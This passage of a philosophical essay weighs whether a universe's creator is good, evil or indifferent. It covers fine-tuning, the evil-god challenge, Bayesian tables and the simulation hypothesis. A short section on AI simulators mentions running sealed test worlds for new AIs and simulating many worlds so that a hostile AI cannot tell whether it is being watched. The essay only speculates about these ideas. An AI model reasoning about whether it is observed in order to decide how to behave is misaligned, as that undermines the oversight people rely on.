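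Step 6 is half right. Life is evidence for a creator only if a creator might want it or make it by accident, but neither has to be likely. If we accept Barnes's figure, life would still be powerful evidence for a designer even if most possible motives wouldn't lead to life.

### When the creator is good by definition

Summing over a creator's possible motives is simpler for theists, because a perfectly good God would care about what is valuable. Donahue thinks this makes the inference from fine-tuning stronger for theism than for a minimal designer. But goodness is part of the theistic hypothesis, so including it lowers the hypothesis's prior probability, as with Waller's designer. Collins thinks the reduction is small, because he accepts Swinburne's argument that God's goodness follows from perfect freedom and knowledge. If that argument fails, theism has some of the tension that Collins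 finds in its rivals.

Even if God is good, God might not make a universe like ours. Manson argues that if God is infinitely valuable, adding creatures would not increase the total value of reality, so God would have no reason to create any. Donahue answers that God could create people for their own sake, so that they could be happy, rather than to increase total value. Donahue's answer seems right, and it fits the ordinary idea of kindness better than Manson's view does.

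A good God might also have made minds in some easier way. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, points out that minds in our universe need carefully chosen constants only because they require complicated things like brains. Anyone who believes God thinks without a body must accept that minds don't always need brains. There could be laws under which a proton and an electron feel delight as they approach each other, and fall in love when they form a hydrogen atom. Under such laws, a God who wanted love and friendship could have had both with almost any physical constants.

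Donahue suggests that we take the laws connecting minds with matter as given and ask only about the constants. He compares this to a murder trial, where a fingerprint on the gun is evidence against the defendant even though nobody could have predicted its exact position, because that position is equally surprising whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The comparison works only if our laws about minds are equally surprising with or without God. Sinhababu thinks God would prefer friendlier laws, and if he is right, taking the actual laws as given leaves out some evidence against God. But that evidence would outweigh a factor anywhere near 10¹³⁶ only if our laws were extraordinarily improbable under theism.

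Some theists say we know too little about God's moral reasons to judge whether God would permit terrible suffering. If they are right, we also know too little to say that God would probably make life, since God might have reasons unknown to us not to. Boyce proposes that these theists look for God's motives in history. He treats the existence of life as already known, and the narrowness of the life-permitting range as the new evidence. Our background knowledge can then include religious experiences and texts that people believe reveal God's intentions. Even an atheist can ask how likely these are to be accurate if theism is true.

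This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing at God's ethics, but it doesn't help much with a minimal designer. A good God might want people to know God's intentions. We have no such reason to expect honest messages from a designer whose character is unknown.

### What the act of creating reveals

So far we have used the sum over motives to ask whether there is a designer. We can also use its separate terms to learn something about the designer's character. Some of the minds that could make a universe are much more likely than others to make feeling creatures, so a mind that has made them is more likely to be one of those. Similarly, someone who owns six dogs is more likely to care about dogs than a person picked at random.

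In a hypothetical example, our prior gives a 98 per cent probability that a creator is indifferent, 1 per cent that it is benevolent and 1 per cent that it is malevolent. A benevolent or malevolent creator, which cares how creatures fare, has a 50 per cent chance of making creatures, while an indifferent one has a 0.1 per cent chance.

| Creator | Prior | Chance of making feeling creatures | Prior × chance | Probability once we know it made them |
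|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | about 46% |
| Indifferent | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% | about 9% |
| Malevolent | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | about 46% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, about 1.1 per cent. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.) The probability of benevolence has risen from one in a hundred to nearly one in two without any evidence about how the creatures are treated. A sceptic who concludes at step 5 that a creator is probably indifferent, and then applies this to the creator of a world with people in it, has not taken the existence of those people into account.

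The total of 1.1 per cent is the probability that a designer with these possible motives would make feeling creatures. We would compare it with Barnes's 1 in 10¹³⁶ when asking whether there is a designer. The probability of life without a designer is irrelevant when we ask what the designer is like, because we are then comparing possible designers with one another. Suppose only one designer in 10¹⁸ would make living things, and that of every thousand that would, 999 want an audience or a laboratory and one is benevolent. The constants would then be very strong evidence for a designer, but the chance that it was benevolent would still be one in a thousand. More precise fine-tuning would not change that chance unless it favoured one motive over another.

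The results for character are very sensitive to how often indifferent creators make feeling creatures. If they do so 1 per cent of the time, the probability of benevolence falls from 46 to about 25 per cent. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, it falls to about 5 per cent, and the probability of indifference rises to 91 per cent. The results also depend on the prior. If benevolence and malevolence each started at one chance in a billion, with the other numbers as in the table, the act of creating would raise the probability of benevolence to only one in two million.

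Indifferent creators might often make life, either because they have a use for it, as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment, or because it is a by-product of something else they want. A creator that wanted sand or paperclips would need stable atoms heavier than hydrogen, and presumably stars to make those atoms, so it would have to choose some of the constants with nearly as much care as one that wanted people. Barnes leaves by-products out of his calculation because he is looking for a minimum. Including them makes life more probable given a designer, which strengthens the case for some designer, but most of the added probability goes to indifferent ones.

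A benevolent creator might also be less likely to make feeling creatures than the table's figures imply. It would care about any creatures it made, but it might choose not to make any for fear that they would suffer. In the original table, malevolence gains exactly as much as benevolence, because a cruel creator needs creatures that can suffer. If benevolent creators made feeling creatures only 10 per cent of the time, and the other numbers stayed the same, the probabilities would be about 14 per cent for benevolence, 14 for indifference and 72 for malevolence.

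## Whether a good creator is more probable than an evil or indifferent one

If a creator has made beings that can feel, it is more likely to care how they fare, but making them doesn't indicate whether it wants them happy or miserable. To judge that, we have to look at their lives. Hume did so in Part XI of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), where the character Philo considers four hypotheses about whatever made the universe: that it is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither.

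Philo thinks a world that mixes happiness with misery can't show that its cause was purely good or purely malicious. If goodness and malice were both at work, he would expect to see them in conflict, but nature follows the same steady laws everywhere. He finds it by far the most probable that the source of all things is neither good nor malicious, and prefers good to ill no more than it prefers heat to cold.

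Philo's case against a mixture of goodness and malice is weak. Steady laws may be evidence against two gods at war, but a single creator can have mixed motives. A scientist might be fond of the creatures in her experiment but care more about her results, and she would have no need to keep changing the laws. Morriston also notes that if the world's mix of good and ill is more probable given indifference than given perfect goodness or perfect malice, we have a reason not to accept either of those, but we could still suspend judgement about all four hypotheses.

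### What indifference predicts

Philo complains that animals need not have felt pain, since fading pleasure would have been enough to send a hungry animal looking for food. In 1989, the philosopher Paul Draper developed this sort of complaint into an argument about probabilities. His hypothesis of indifference is that no benevolent or malevolent action by a nonhuman person explains the nature or condition of sentient beings on Earth. He asks whether the facts about pain and pleasure are more probable on this hypothesis or on theism. In *Draper's Argument*, Alvin Plantinga explains that these facts include how much of each there is, who feels it and in what circumstances.

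Secular Frontier's *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* sets out the biological part of the argument. Most parts of an animal help it to survive and reproduce, and so do pain and pleasure. A burn makes the animal pull away, and the taste of food makes it eat. If nobody cares how animals feel, we should expect their feelings to serve survival and reproduction, just as their lungs do. But if a good God made them, that God would have moral reasons for deciding who suffers and when, because pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good. It would be surprising if those reasons so often matched the needs of reproduction.

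A good deal of pain also has no use. A deer trapped by a forest fire goes on suffering after it can no longer escape. Natural selection would produce such pain as a by-product, since a pain response that is useful on average will sometimes continue when it can't help the animal. A good God would need some reason to allow this pain.

Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, rejects each of Draper's arguments. *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference* defends Draper against two other critics, Peter van Inwagen and William Alston. A theist can fairly say that a good God who wanted animals to look after themselves in a dangerous world would have to give them some warning of danger. This makes useful pain less surprising, but it doesn't explain pain that doesn't help the animal, such as the deer's.

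The same facts count against a malevolent creator, which would have no obvious reason to make eating pleasant or to let pain stop when a wound heals. But Draper's hypothesis would be true whether an indifferent mind made us or nobody did, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence for an indifferent creator.

### The evil-god challenge

Most people never seriously consider an evil creator. In *The evil-god challenge*, the philosopher Stephen Law (2010) asks theists why it is much more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing god who is all-good than in one who is all-evil. He says they usually dismiss the evil god because the world contains too much good, and asks why the world's evil isn't an equally strong reason to dismiss the good one.

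Law's symmetry thesis is that the two beliefs are about equally reasonable. Part of his case is that most arguments for God's existence don't reveal God's character, and so support both gods equally. The rest is that an explanation of why a good God allows evil, known as a theodicy, usually has a mirror image that explains why an evil god allows good. John Collins (2018), in a paper also called *The evil-god challenge*, adds several more to Law's list. (He is not the Robin Collins who defends the fine-tuning argument.)

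| Why a good God might allow evil | Why an evil god might allow good |
|---|---|
| Without free will, nobody could freely choose to do good | Without free will, nobody could freely choose to do evil |
| Suffering builds character | Losing happiness or love makes people meaner and more desperate |
| Eternal bliss will make up for suffering | Eternal torment will make up for happiness |
| Suffering tests people's faith | Happiness makes it irrational to believe in an evil god, and the god enjoys irrational worship |
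| Some suffering is just punishment | Some happiness is an unjust reward for the wicked |
| God's reasons are beyond our understanding | The evil god's reasons are beyond our understanding |

Collins thinks some religious beliefs fit an evil god better than a good one. One is the belief that everyone goes to either heaven or hell. People vary gradually in how kind or generous they are, so with any cutoff, two almost identical people would meet opposite fates. The philosopher Theodore Sider used this to argue that no perfectly just God would set up such an afterlife, but an evil god might do so because it is unjust.

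A critic could object that this evil god wants suffering in one row of the table, injustice in another and irrationality in a third. Collins grants this objection, but says that theists similarly describe a God who wants people to be virtuous, faithful, happy or justly treated, depending on what needs explaining. The objection is fair in both cases because each added aim lowers the prior probability, as it did for Waller's designer.

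Hendricks and Mooney distinguish two challenges. The first is to give a reason for preferring the good God to the evil one. The second is an argument against theism. Its premises are that the world's good rules out an evil god and that the world's evil is equally strong evidence against a good one, and its conclusion is that both beliefs are unreasonable. This argument works only if the two gods have similar prior probabilities. If the good God were a thousand times more probable at the start, equally strong evidence against both would leave that ratio unchanged.

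The evil god challenge also assumes that people reject an evil god because of the good in the world, and they may not. In *Meeting the evil god challenge*, Page and Baker-Hytch asked about 60 philosophers who believe in God for their main reason for rejecting an evil god, and only three cited the good in the world. They add that people who find it obvious that the world contains too much good for an evil god tend to find it just as obvious that it contains far more good than evil. If so, the good in the world is stronger evidence against an evil god than the evil is against a good God.

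### Whether goodness makes the hypothesis simpler

One argument for favoring a good creator is that it is simpler, and therefore more probable before we look at the world. According to Hendricks and Mooney, Swinburne holds that unlimited power and knowledge are simpler than any particular limited amount. Scientists have likewise tended to prefer hypotheses in which a speed is infinite or a mass is zero. Calum Miller compares God's unlimited attributes to general laws, such as the law that all electrons have a negative charge, which are simpler than laws with exceptions.

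Collins answers that this argument favours unlimited gods over limited ones, but Law's evil god is unlimited too. To prefer the good God, Swinburne has to rely on his derivation of goodness from knowledge and freedom, which implies that an evil god would need an extra desire to do harm. If that derivation fails, a good creator would also need an extra desire, to help, while an indifferent creator would need neither. An indifferent creator must still want something in order to create, but a wish to count sand is hardly more complicated than a wish for happy creatures.

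Law himself doubts that simplicity matters much here. It is simpler to believe that a thousand elves live in the English town of Swindon than to believe that they also have fairies on their heads, but neither belief is reasonable. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know whether to believe in God at all, but it doesn't help if we already suppose that there is a creator and want to know what it is like. If we learned that Swindon had elves, we should expect them to have no fairies on their heads, because that is the simpler hypothesis.

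Page and Baker-Hytch offer a different reason to give the evil god a low prior. Several theories about the nature of goodness leave no room for such a being. If the probability that at least one of these theories is true is *n*, the probability of an evil god can be no more than 1 − *n*. They list four views of how God is related to morality:

- Things are good when they function as they should, and evil is only a failure to do so. A wholly evil being could not then be the source of everything, because evil depends on there being something good to go wrong.
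- Whatever God wills is good because God wills it.
- God's character is the standard of goodness.
- Moral standards are independent of God.

They argue that only the last is clearly compatible with an evil god. A good God is compatible with all four.

Augustine argued that evil is only a lack of good, since a wound that heals doesn't go somewhere else. Collins replies that when a healthy body falls ill, its health doesn't go anywhere either, so by the same reasoning good would be only a lack of evil. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer did think that happiness was just the end of pain, since we notice where a shoe pinches but not the health of the rest of the body. Page and Baker-Hytch think they have an argument that Collins can't reverse. They argue that good cakes, good cars and good assassins have only one quality in common, which is that each meets the standard for its kind, while bad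 ones fail to meet it, and that nobody uses "good" and "bad" the other way round.

These theories may be right about what we can call a creator, but they do little to rule out one that would harm its creatures. Suppose that whatever God wills is good, and that God wills everyone's endless torture. God would not be evil on this theory, but everyone would still be in agony. A malevolent creator, as defined here, wants its creatures to fare badly, and it can want this whatever the correct theory of goodness is. Even if pain is only a failure of something to work as it should, a creator could make creatures in order to watch them fail.

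Moral knowledge may always bring a motive to do good, in which case a perfectly evil creator could not be all-knowing. Graham Oppy grants this for the sake of argument in *God, God\*, and God’*, but he argues that a perfectly evil being otherwise as much like God as possible could still know and do enough to make a universe. If someone finds a fault in this being too, there are many others to consider. Oppy thinks theists would need a general reason to prefer God to all of them, and simplicity is a natural candidate.

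Oppy doubts that simplicity can settle the question, because what seems simple to someone depends on what else they believe. Someone who rejects fortune-telling will think tea leaves, crystal balls and sheep's entrails about equally likely to reveal the future. Similarly, most people who don't believe in God see the various possible gods as on a par. But a theist's other beliefs may make God seem by far the simplest of them, and Oppy thinks a theist can reasonably trust that judgement. If he is right, the evil-god hypothesis is useful for resisting arguments for theism but unlikely to persuade a reasonable theist to abandon it.

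Some theists argue more directly for a good god. They use the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the idea of a perfect being, and certain versions of it conclude that this being is perfectly good. Law replies that few philosophers accept these arguments and that they can be parodied to argue for an evil god. His critics answer that an argument's popularity doesn't determine whether it is sound, and that the parodies may not work against recent versions. Such an argument gives a reason to reject the symmetry between a good and an evil god only to people who find it convincing.

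### Whether the world counts equally against both

The symmetry might also break if good and evil creators differ in what they would make. Page and Baker-Hytch think a good God would very probably make conscious beings, because goodness tends to spread and a loving being wants someone to share its love with. They are less sure that an evil god would. A being full of hatred might hate even itself, and stay alone in misery without making anything. In the last section's example, good and evil creators each had a 50 per cent chance of making feeling creatures. If we halve the evil creator's chance to 25 per cent, then given that feeling creatures exist, the probability of a good creator is about 59 per cent, an indifferent one 12 per cent and an evil one 29 per cent.

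This is a reasonable guess about pure hatred, but a malevolent creator need not hate itself. A creator that enjoyed watching others suffer would have a strong reason to create them.

Page and Baker-Hytch have a better argument about free will. They compare a mixed world like ours, where people are free and life often goes badly, with a torture world, where people have no freedom and spend their whole lives in pain, watching their families suffer too. Everyone they asked would much rather live in the mixed world. An evil god that wanted things to be as bad as possible should therefore have made the torture world. Giving people freedom would be a mistake, since they might use it to improve their lives.

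In a bliss world, people would feel nothing but pleasure and make no choices. Many of us would prefer the mixed world to that, or at least find it hard to decide. So our mixed world is stronger evidence against an evil god, who has a very strong reason to make a torture world, than against a good God, who has no overwhelming reason to make a bliss world.

Collins thinks freedom can make things worse. In *Sophie's Choice*, a doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will be murdered. Her guilt over the choice eventually leads her to kill herself, as it would have whichever child she had named. An evil god might think this kind of suffering worth the risk that people will sometimes be kind. This explains why an evil god might allow some freedom, but not all the ordinary freedom that people use to cook dinner and visit their friends.

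The argument about bliss is weaker than the one about torture. People who prefer a mixed world to a blissful one are probably imagining a life much like their own, but a baby who dies of a painful disease never gets to make the choices that are supposed to make such a world worthwhile. Even so, the comparison somewhat supports a good God over an evil one.

In *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018), Perry Hendricks instead accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument and denies that the good in the world is a reason to reject an evil god. We may be unable to think of any reason an evil god would have for allowing so much good, but that doesn't show there isn't one. If we search a small garden and find no rabbit, there probably isn't one there. Looking for an evil god's reasons is more like searching an enormous garden with poor eyesight, when there are parts we can't enter.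 If the good in the world doesn't make an evil god unreasonable, then by the symmetry the evil in the world doesn't make a good God unreasonable.

Law objects that this kind of doubt would extend to our senses. If God might have unknown reasons for doing anything, God might have unknown reasons to deceive us, and we couldn't trust our eyes even when we see an orange on a table. Hendricks answers with the example of an essay by Alston, who reveals near the end that he chose its title to mislead readers. Any author might have a reason to do the same, and we can't tell in advance which ones do, but we still reasonably expect a book to be about what its title suggests.

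The comparison is not very close, because we have seen many titles and know that most are accurate, whereas we have no record of how creators behave. Even if Hendricks is right, his argument protects belief in an evil god as much as belief in a good one. A theist can use it to answer someone who uses the evil god to refute theism, but it gives no reason to think our creator is good.

### From a creator to a good creator

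Hendricks and Mooney think philosophers have paid too much attention to the evil god. They think the gap problem matters more, and that the size of the gap between a creator and the God of theism depends on the argument. One argument holds that things that might not have existed must be explained by something that had to exist. Even if it succeeds, that thing might be the first state of the physical universe, which isn't a mind. Other arguments show at most that theism explains some fact better than the view that there are no supernatural beings, and don't compare theism with a limited god or a committee of gods.

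*An Argument for Humean Creationism* (Everett, 2010) quotes passages in which Hume's Philo had already imagined such makers. Philo points out that we may admire the genius of the carpenter who built a beautiful ship, until we meet him and find a dull workman who copied a design that others had improved over many centuries. He adds that many worlds may have been "botched and bungled" before anyone managed to make ours. And since it takes many people to build a ship or a city, several gods may have worked together on the world, and none of them would need to be especially wise or kind.

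Solving the whole gap problem would also answer Law, because a good reason to prefer God to every rival is a reason to prefer God to an evil god. Hendricks and Mooney point out that an answer to Law need not solve the gap problem. Page and Baker-Hytch's torture world, for example, may show that our creator is not evil, but an indifferent creator has no reason to make a torture world. The argument therefore doesn't count against an indifferent creator, which is the more serious rival for anyone who starts from mind space.

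### Updating on a mixed world

We can compare the three hypotheses using Bayes' rule, with illustrative numbers to show how the parts of the argument affect one another. We start with the shares from the last section's example, which already take into account that the creator made feeling creatures. Now we add that the creatures' lives contain a great deal of both happiness and misery. Suppose a good creator would make such a mixed world only 1 per cent of the time, because it would usually make a better one, and an evil creator also only 1 per cent of the time, because it would usually make a worse one. Suppose also that an indifferent creator, which aims at neither happiness nor misery, would make a mixed world 20 per cent of the time.

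| Creator | Starting share | Chance of a mixed world | Share × chance | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 46% | 1% | 0.46% | about 17% |
| Indifferent | 9% | 20% | 1.8% | about 66% |
| Evil | 46% | 1% | 0.46% | about 17% |

The indifferent creator goes from the least likely of the three to the most likely, which is Philo's conclusion. The result depends on the ratio of 20 to 1, not on the individual percentages. Page and Baker-Hytch's comparison of bliss with torture would change it a little. If a good creator had a 2 per cent chance of making a mixed world and an evil one had a 1 per cent chance, the probabilities would be about 29 per cent for a good creator, 57 per cent for an indifferent one and 14 per cent for an evil one. Good and evil creators would no longer be equally likely, but an indifferent creator would still be the most likely.

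A theist can do more by explaining why a good creator would allow suffering. Draper thinks we should judge such an explanation in two parts, by asking how likely it is to be true if God exists, and how likely the facts would be if it were true. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a good creator would value free will enough to accept the suffering that comes with it, and that a creator with this priority would make a mixed world half the time. Other good creators still make one 1 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a mixed world from a good creator is then:

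(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.059

This is nearly six times the original 1 per cent, enough to put the good creator ahead. But if Law and Collins are right, an evil creator might value free will just as highly because it makes wickedness possible.

| What the explanation achieves | Good | Indifferent | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation works | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Free will partly explains suffering, and its mirror image fails | 55% | 36% | 9% |
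| Free will partly explains suffering, and its mirror image works equally well | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| Suffering is no more surprising from a good creator than from an indifferent one, and the mirror image fails | 80% | 16% | 4% |

With these starting shares, even a weak explanation of suffering can make a good creator more probable than an indifferent one. It only has to give a good creator more than about a 4 per cent chance of making a mixed world. But it can't make a good creator more probable than an evil one if a parallel explanation accounts equally well for the good in an evil creator's world. Theists therefore need an explanation that works only for a good creator, such as Page and Baker-Hytch's claim that love requires freedom but cruelty doesn't.

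The starting shares matter even more. They came from a prior of one in a hundred for benevolence. With the last section's alternative prior of one in a billion, a good creator would remain very improbable even if suffering were completely explained, so no theodicy will persuade someone who accepts step 3 of the sceptical argument, that benevolent minds are extremely rare. Accepting Swinburne's derivation allows a much higher prior for goodness, in which case a modest theodicy may be enough.

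The 1 per cent figures are also too low, because they fit only creators that are perfectly good or perfectly evil and can do anything. Benevolence, as defined here, only requires giving some weight to the creatures' welfare, and a benevolent creator might have limited power or other priorities. Suppose half of the good creators and half of the evil ones are limited in one of these ways, and would make a mixed world as often as an indifferent creator does. The shares become about 42 per cent good, 16 per cent indifferent and 42 per cent evil, close to where they started. The mixture of happiness and misery is strong evidence against a creator with one overriding aim for its creatures and the power to achieve it, but hardly any evidence against one that wishes them well and has limited power.

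## Creators who were themselves evolved or built

Anyone with limited power who runs our world on a computer must have evolved or been built by other minds. Step 4 of the sceptical argument assumes that our maker had no origin like ours, so it may be false of a simulator. We can therefore ask what a simulator's origin would lead it to want.

### The simulation argument

Philosophy Bear used the simulation argument to conclude that we probably live in a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, drew a more cautious conclusion, which is that at least one of these statements is true:

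1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives long enough to gain the computing power to simulate its own past in detail.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that gain this power use it to run many such simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He estimates that simulating every human brain in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At that speed, the simulation would take at most about a millionth of a second.

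Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach this stage, f_I the fraction of those that want to simulate their past, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a hundred reaches this stage, and only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, but each of these runs a million. The product is 100, so there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. f_sim can be low when N is enormous only if at least one of the other two fractions is close to zero.

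Bostrom thinks that if we knew this fraction and had no other relevant information, we should take it as the probability that we live in a simulation. Similarly, if 99 per cent of people had a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be 99 per cent sure that you had it too. But we don't know the fraction, and in 2003 he thought it sensible to divide our confidence roughly evenly among the three statements. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he still gives the third only a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a figure. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we live in a simulation between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and quotes Chalmers's estimate of at least about 25 per cent.

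Simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world, and they might well be finite, so Swinburne's derivation of goodness from unlimited power doesn't apply to them. They might also have a creator of their own, and some philosophers of religion use this possibility to defend theism. If simulators with free will chose to put earthquakes in our world, earthquakes are wrongs done by creatures, like murders, and God may have the same reason for allowing both. So even if we could show that our simulators were callous, we would learn very little about whatever made their world.

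### Three kinds of simulator

Bostrom sees no obvious way to estimate how much simulators would resemble us, except by speculating about why they would run simulations. Their reasons probably depend on whether they are evolved beings, AI systems that inherited their makers' values, or AI systems that did not.

Evolved beings, and descendants who keep something of their nature, probably have some capacity for care, since caring for the young and cooperating in groups are useful to many species. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, expects simulators to have the motives people have for simulating things today, such as science, engineering and prediction. Simulating universes with different laws, for instance, would help scientists understand which universes are possible. A historian who wanted to know how a war might have ended would need simulated people to react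 as real people do, so she would have a reason to leave their fear and pain in place even if she pitied them.

Entertainment is a less reassuring motive. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that most simulations people make now are films, games and books. They also think most human lives would make a boring game. People in a simulation made for entertainment should expect adventures, and probably disasters, because a peaceful world is dull to watch.

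Turchin and colleagues think aliens are more likely to be simulating us than our own descendants are. Any civilisation that sees no others would want to know how often civilisations arise and what becomes of them, and it could find out by simulating many kinds. We might then matter to our simulators about as much as the dragons in a computer game matter to us.

Simulators might not know that they had created anyone. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates a 60 per cent chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible if technology keeps advancing over the next century. If they do, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people will deliberately run them in large numbers, and about a 40 per cent chance that people will do so without believing that anyone inside is conscious. Both could happen. A simulator who didn't believe we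 were conscious might be kind to every creature it recognised as conscious and still disregard our welfare.

Chalmers finds it quite plausible that any simulator of our world would be an AI. An AI that inherited its makers' values could be kind only if those values were kind. If its makers cared about nobody except themselves, it might serve them faithfully and ignore everyone it simulated. An AI with kinder values might simulate people to bring back the dead by reconstructing their lives, or to create so many happy people that most of the minds that ever exist are happy.

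Turchin and colleagues suggest that a kind AI could also reduce the suffering in its simulations by switching off people's experiences during intense pain and leaving them with false memories of it. Bostrom had mentioned a more extreme version, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions. He called it far-fetched and noted that nobody could take it seriously while in pain.

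Turchin and colleagues also give rough guesses at how many simulations some purposes would require:

| Purpose | Simulations needed | What it might mean for the people inside |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing back the dead | One, if it goes well | They repeat their old lives, pain included, and then get better ones |
| Working out what humans value | A few | The AI studies their values but may not care how they fare |
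| Producing data to train an AI | Not very many | Their lives matter for what an AI can learn from them |
| Testing a new AI in a sealed world | Tens to thousands | Their world may end when the test does |
| Making hostile AIs afraid to harm people | Perhaps trillions | The simulator may wish them well but has to make the danger look real |

If a benevolent AI simulates enough hostile ones, a hostile AI cannot be sure that it is in the real world, and may leave people alone in case someone is watching. A benevolent simulator could therefore have a strong reason to run many worlds in which things seem to be going badly.

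### The paperclip maximizer as simulator

An AI that did not inherit its makers' values might want to predict its rivals. In the LessWrong post *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) argue that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, their term for an AI whose goal has nothing to do with us. The AI expects to meet other superintelligences as it spreads through space, and wants to know what they will be like so it can decide how heavily to arm itself and what it could trade. There are far fewer kinds of evolved species than kinds of possible AI, so it simulates evolved species and records which AIs they build.

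The hypothesis would explain why we seem to be living just before the arrival of superintelligence, because the simulator wants to study that period. It would also explain suffering, because a paperclip maximizer has no reason to prevent it. Miller and Turchin suggest that reckless species would appear in more simulations than sensible ones. An AI can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, so the simulator would need a larger sample of the species whose AIs go wrong.

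Miller and Turchin list several ways they could be mistaken. All superintelligences might be predictable to one another without any simulations, or intelligent life might be so rare that the maximizer expects never to meet a rival. A commenter on the post raises a more serious objection, which is that engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule, and an AI that only wanted to know what humans would build could probably use a much simpler model, perhaps with no conscious minds in it. Another commenter points out that an AI with good values would want the same information about its rivals. Prediction is therefore useful to almost any powerful mind, so if somebody is predicting us, that doesn't show they are indifferent. The suffering in the world would also be no more surprising if nobody had made the world.

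In a follow-up, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin ask the simulator to keep us running. Appealing to pity would not persuade it, so they would have to offer it something it wanted. A commenter on the original post proposed pausing AI development, because the simulator would have to keep our world running to find out what happened.

### Counting people instead of simulators

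Even if most simulators are kind, most simulated people could have an indifferent one. To estimate who made us, we have to weigh each kind of simulator by the number of people it creates:

people made by one kind = simulators of that kind × simulations each × conscious people in each

The earlier argument treated the act of creating as evidence that a creator wants creatures. How much each mind creates matters here too. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 simulators are kind and each simulates its own history once, while the remaining one is indifferent and runs a million simulations to predict its rivals. Nearly all the simulations would then have an indifferent creator.

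| Simulators | Number | Simulations each | Conscious people in each | Share of simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 999 | 1 | 10 billion | 0.1% |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 million | 10 billion | 99.9% |

Someone who knew only that they were one of these people should be 99.9 per cent sure that their simulator was indifferent, although only one simulator in a thousand is.

The result can easily go the other way. Miller and Turchin expect the maximizer to save computing power by leaving many apparent people without consciousness. If it fully simulates only the 1,000 people in each world who have the most influence over AI, it creates a billion conscious people in total. The kind simulators create about ten trillion, so the maximizer's share falls to 0.01 per cent. Saving computing power this way lets an indifferent simulator run more worlds, but with fewer conscious people in each.

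Schwitzgebel and Chalmers disagree about how far to take this way of counting. In Schwitzgebel's example, a civilisation runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and a single simulation of a planet with a billion people. A simulated person is a thousand times more likely to be on the planet. Schwitzgebel accepts the arithmetic but warns that large simulations take more resources and might be much rarer than in the example. Chalmers replies that the example already allows for this by making small simulations a million times more common. He still gives about a one in ten chance that, if we live in a simulation, it is a small one. Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single mind would have to outnumber simulations of all humanity by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

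We should also count only people who might be us. If a kind simulator made a trillion people who lived in obvious bliss, we would know we were not among them. Kind simulators could therefore create most of the people who ever live, but very few worlds like ours.

### Competition, moral progress and suffering

In *Does the simulation have an evil or indifferent designer?* (Marginal Revolution, 2008), the economist Tyler Cowen asks which designers would produce the most simulations. Good designers are at a disadvantage because they have to respect ethical limits, just as promising to grow apples in an environmentally friendly way makes it harder to grow them cheaply. Evil designers are at a disadvantage too, because pursuing any special intention leaves them able to produce fewer simulations. Most things in our world are made by machines that have no intentions toward them, and Cowen infers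 that our designer is probably indifferent to us.

Cowen's argument is convincing if simulators compete to supply the same product at the lowest price. But people also make things because they want them to exist, and then caring about the product leads them to make more of it. Few people would have a child if they were indifferent to children. An AI that wanted most minds to be happy would run as many happy simulations as it could, while an indifferent AI with no use for people would run none. The argument is strongest for simulations with some other purpose, such as research or prediction, where kindness only uses extra resources.

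Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, expects most simulators to be kind. He argues that only a civilisation whose members cooperate could become advanced enough to simulate a world, and that malevolent beings could not cooperate for long. As cooperation spreads, a civilisation's moral circle, the beings it thinks worth caring about, tends to grow. His evidence from human history includes the abolition of slavery and torture, votes for women, the falling share of deaths caused by war, and growing concern for animals. A much older civilisation would probably include simulated people in its moral circle and would not give them plagues and earthquakes. Since our world has both, Facal concludes that we are less likely to be living in a simulation, though he doesn't say how much less.

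Facal considers several replies. One is that a single cruel person might have made our world against everyone else's wishes. Facal thinks one person would not have the resources, but on Bostrom's figures, anyone with brief access to one planet-sized computer would have enough. Another reply is that our suffering might produce some great benefit in the simulators' world, such as a way to prevent a pandemic. Facal answers that they could have used unconscious models instead. A third is that the simulators might be unable to intervene once a simulation is running. He thinks moral beings would have built in an automatic stop, but he accepts that we can't tell whether our world is bad enough to trigger it. More generally, he argues that each reply adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable.

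That is fair, but his own argument applies only to civilisations that gained power by cooperating, and an AI that had displaced its makers might never have cooperated with anybody. The historical evidence is also mixed. People developed factory farming in the same centuries in which they abolished slavery, and farm animals, like simulated people, are useful to those who keep them and cannot bargain.

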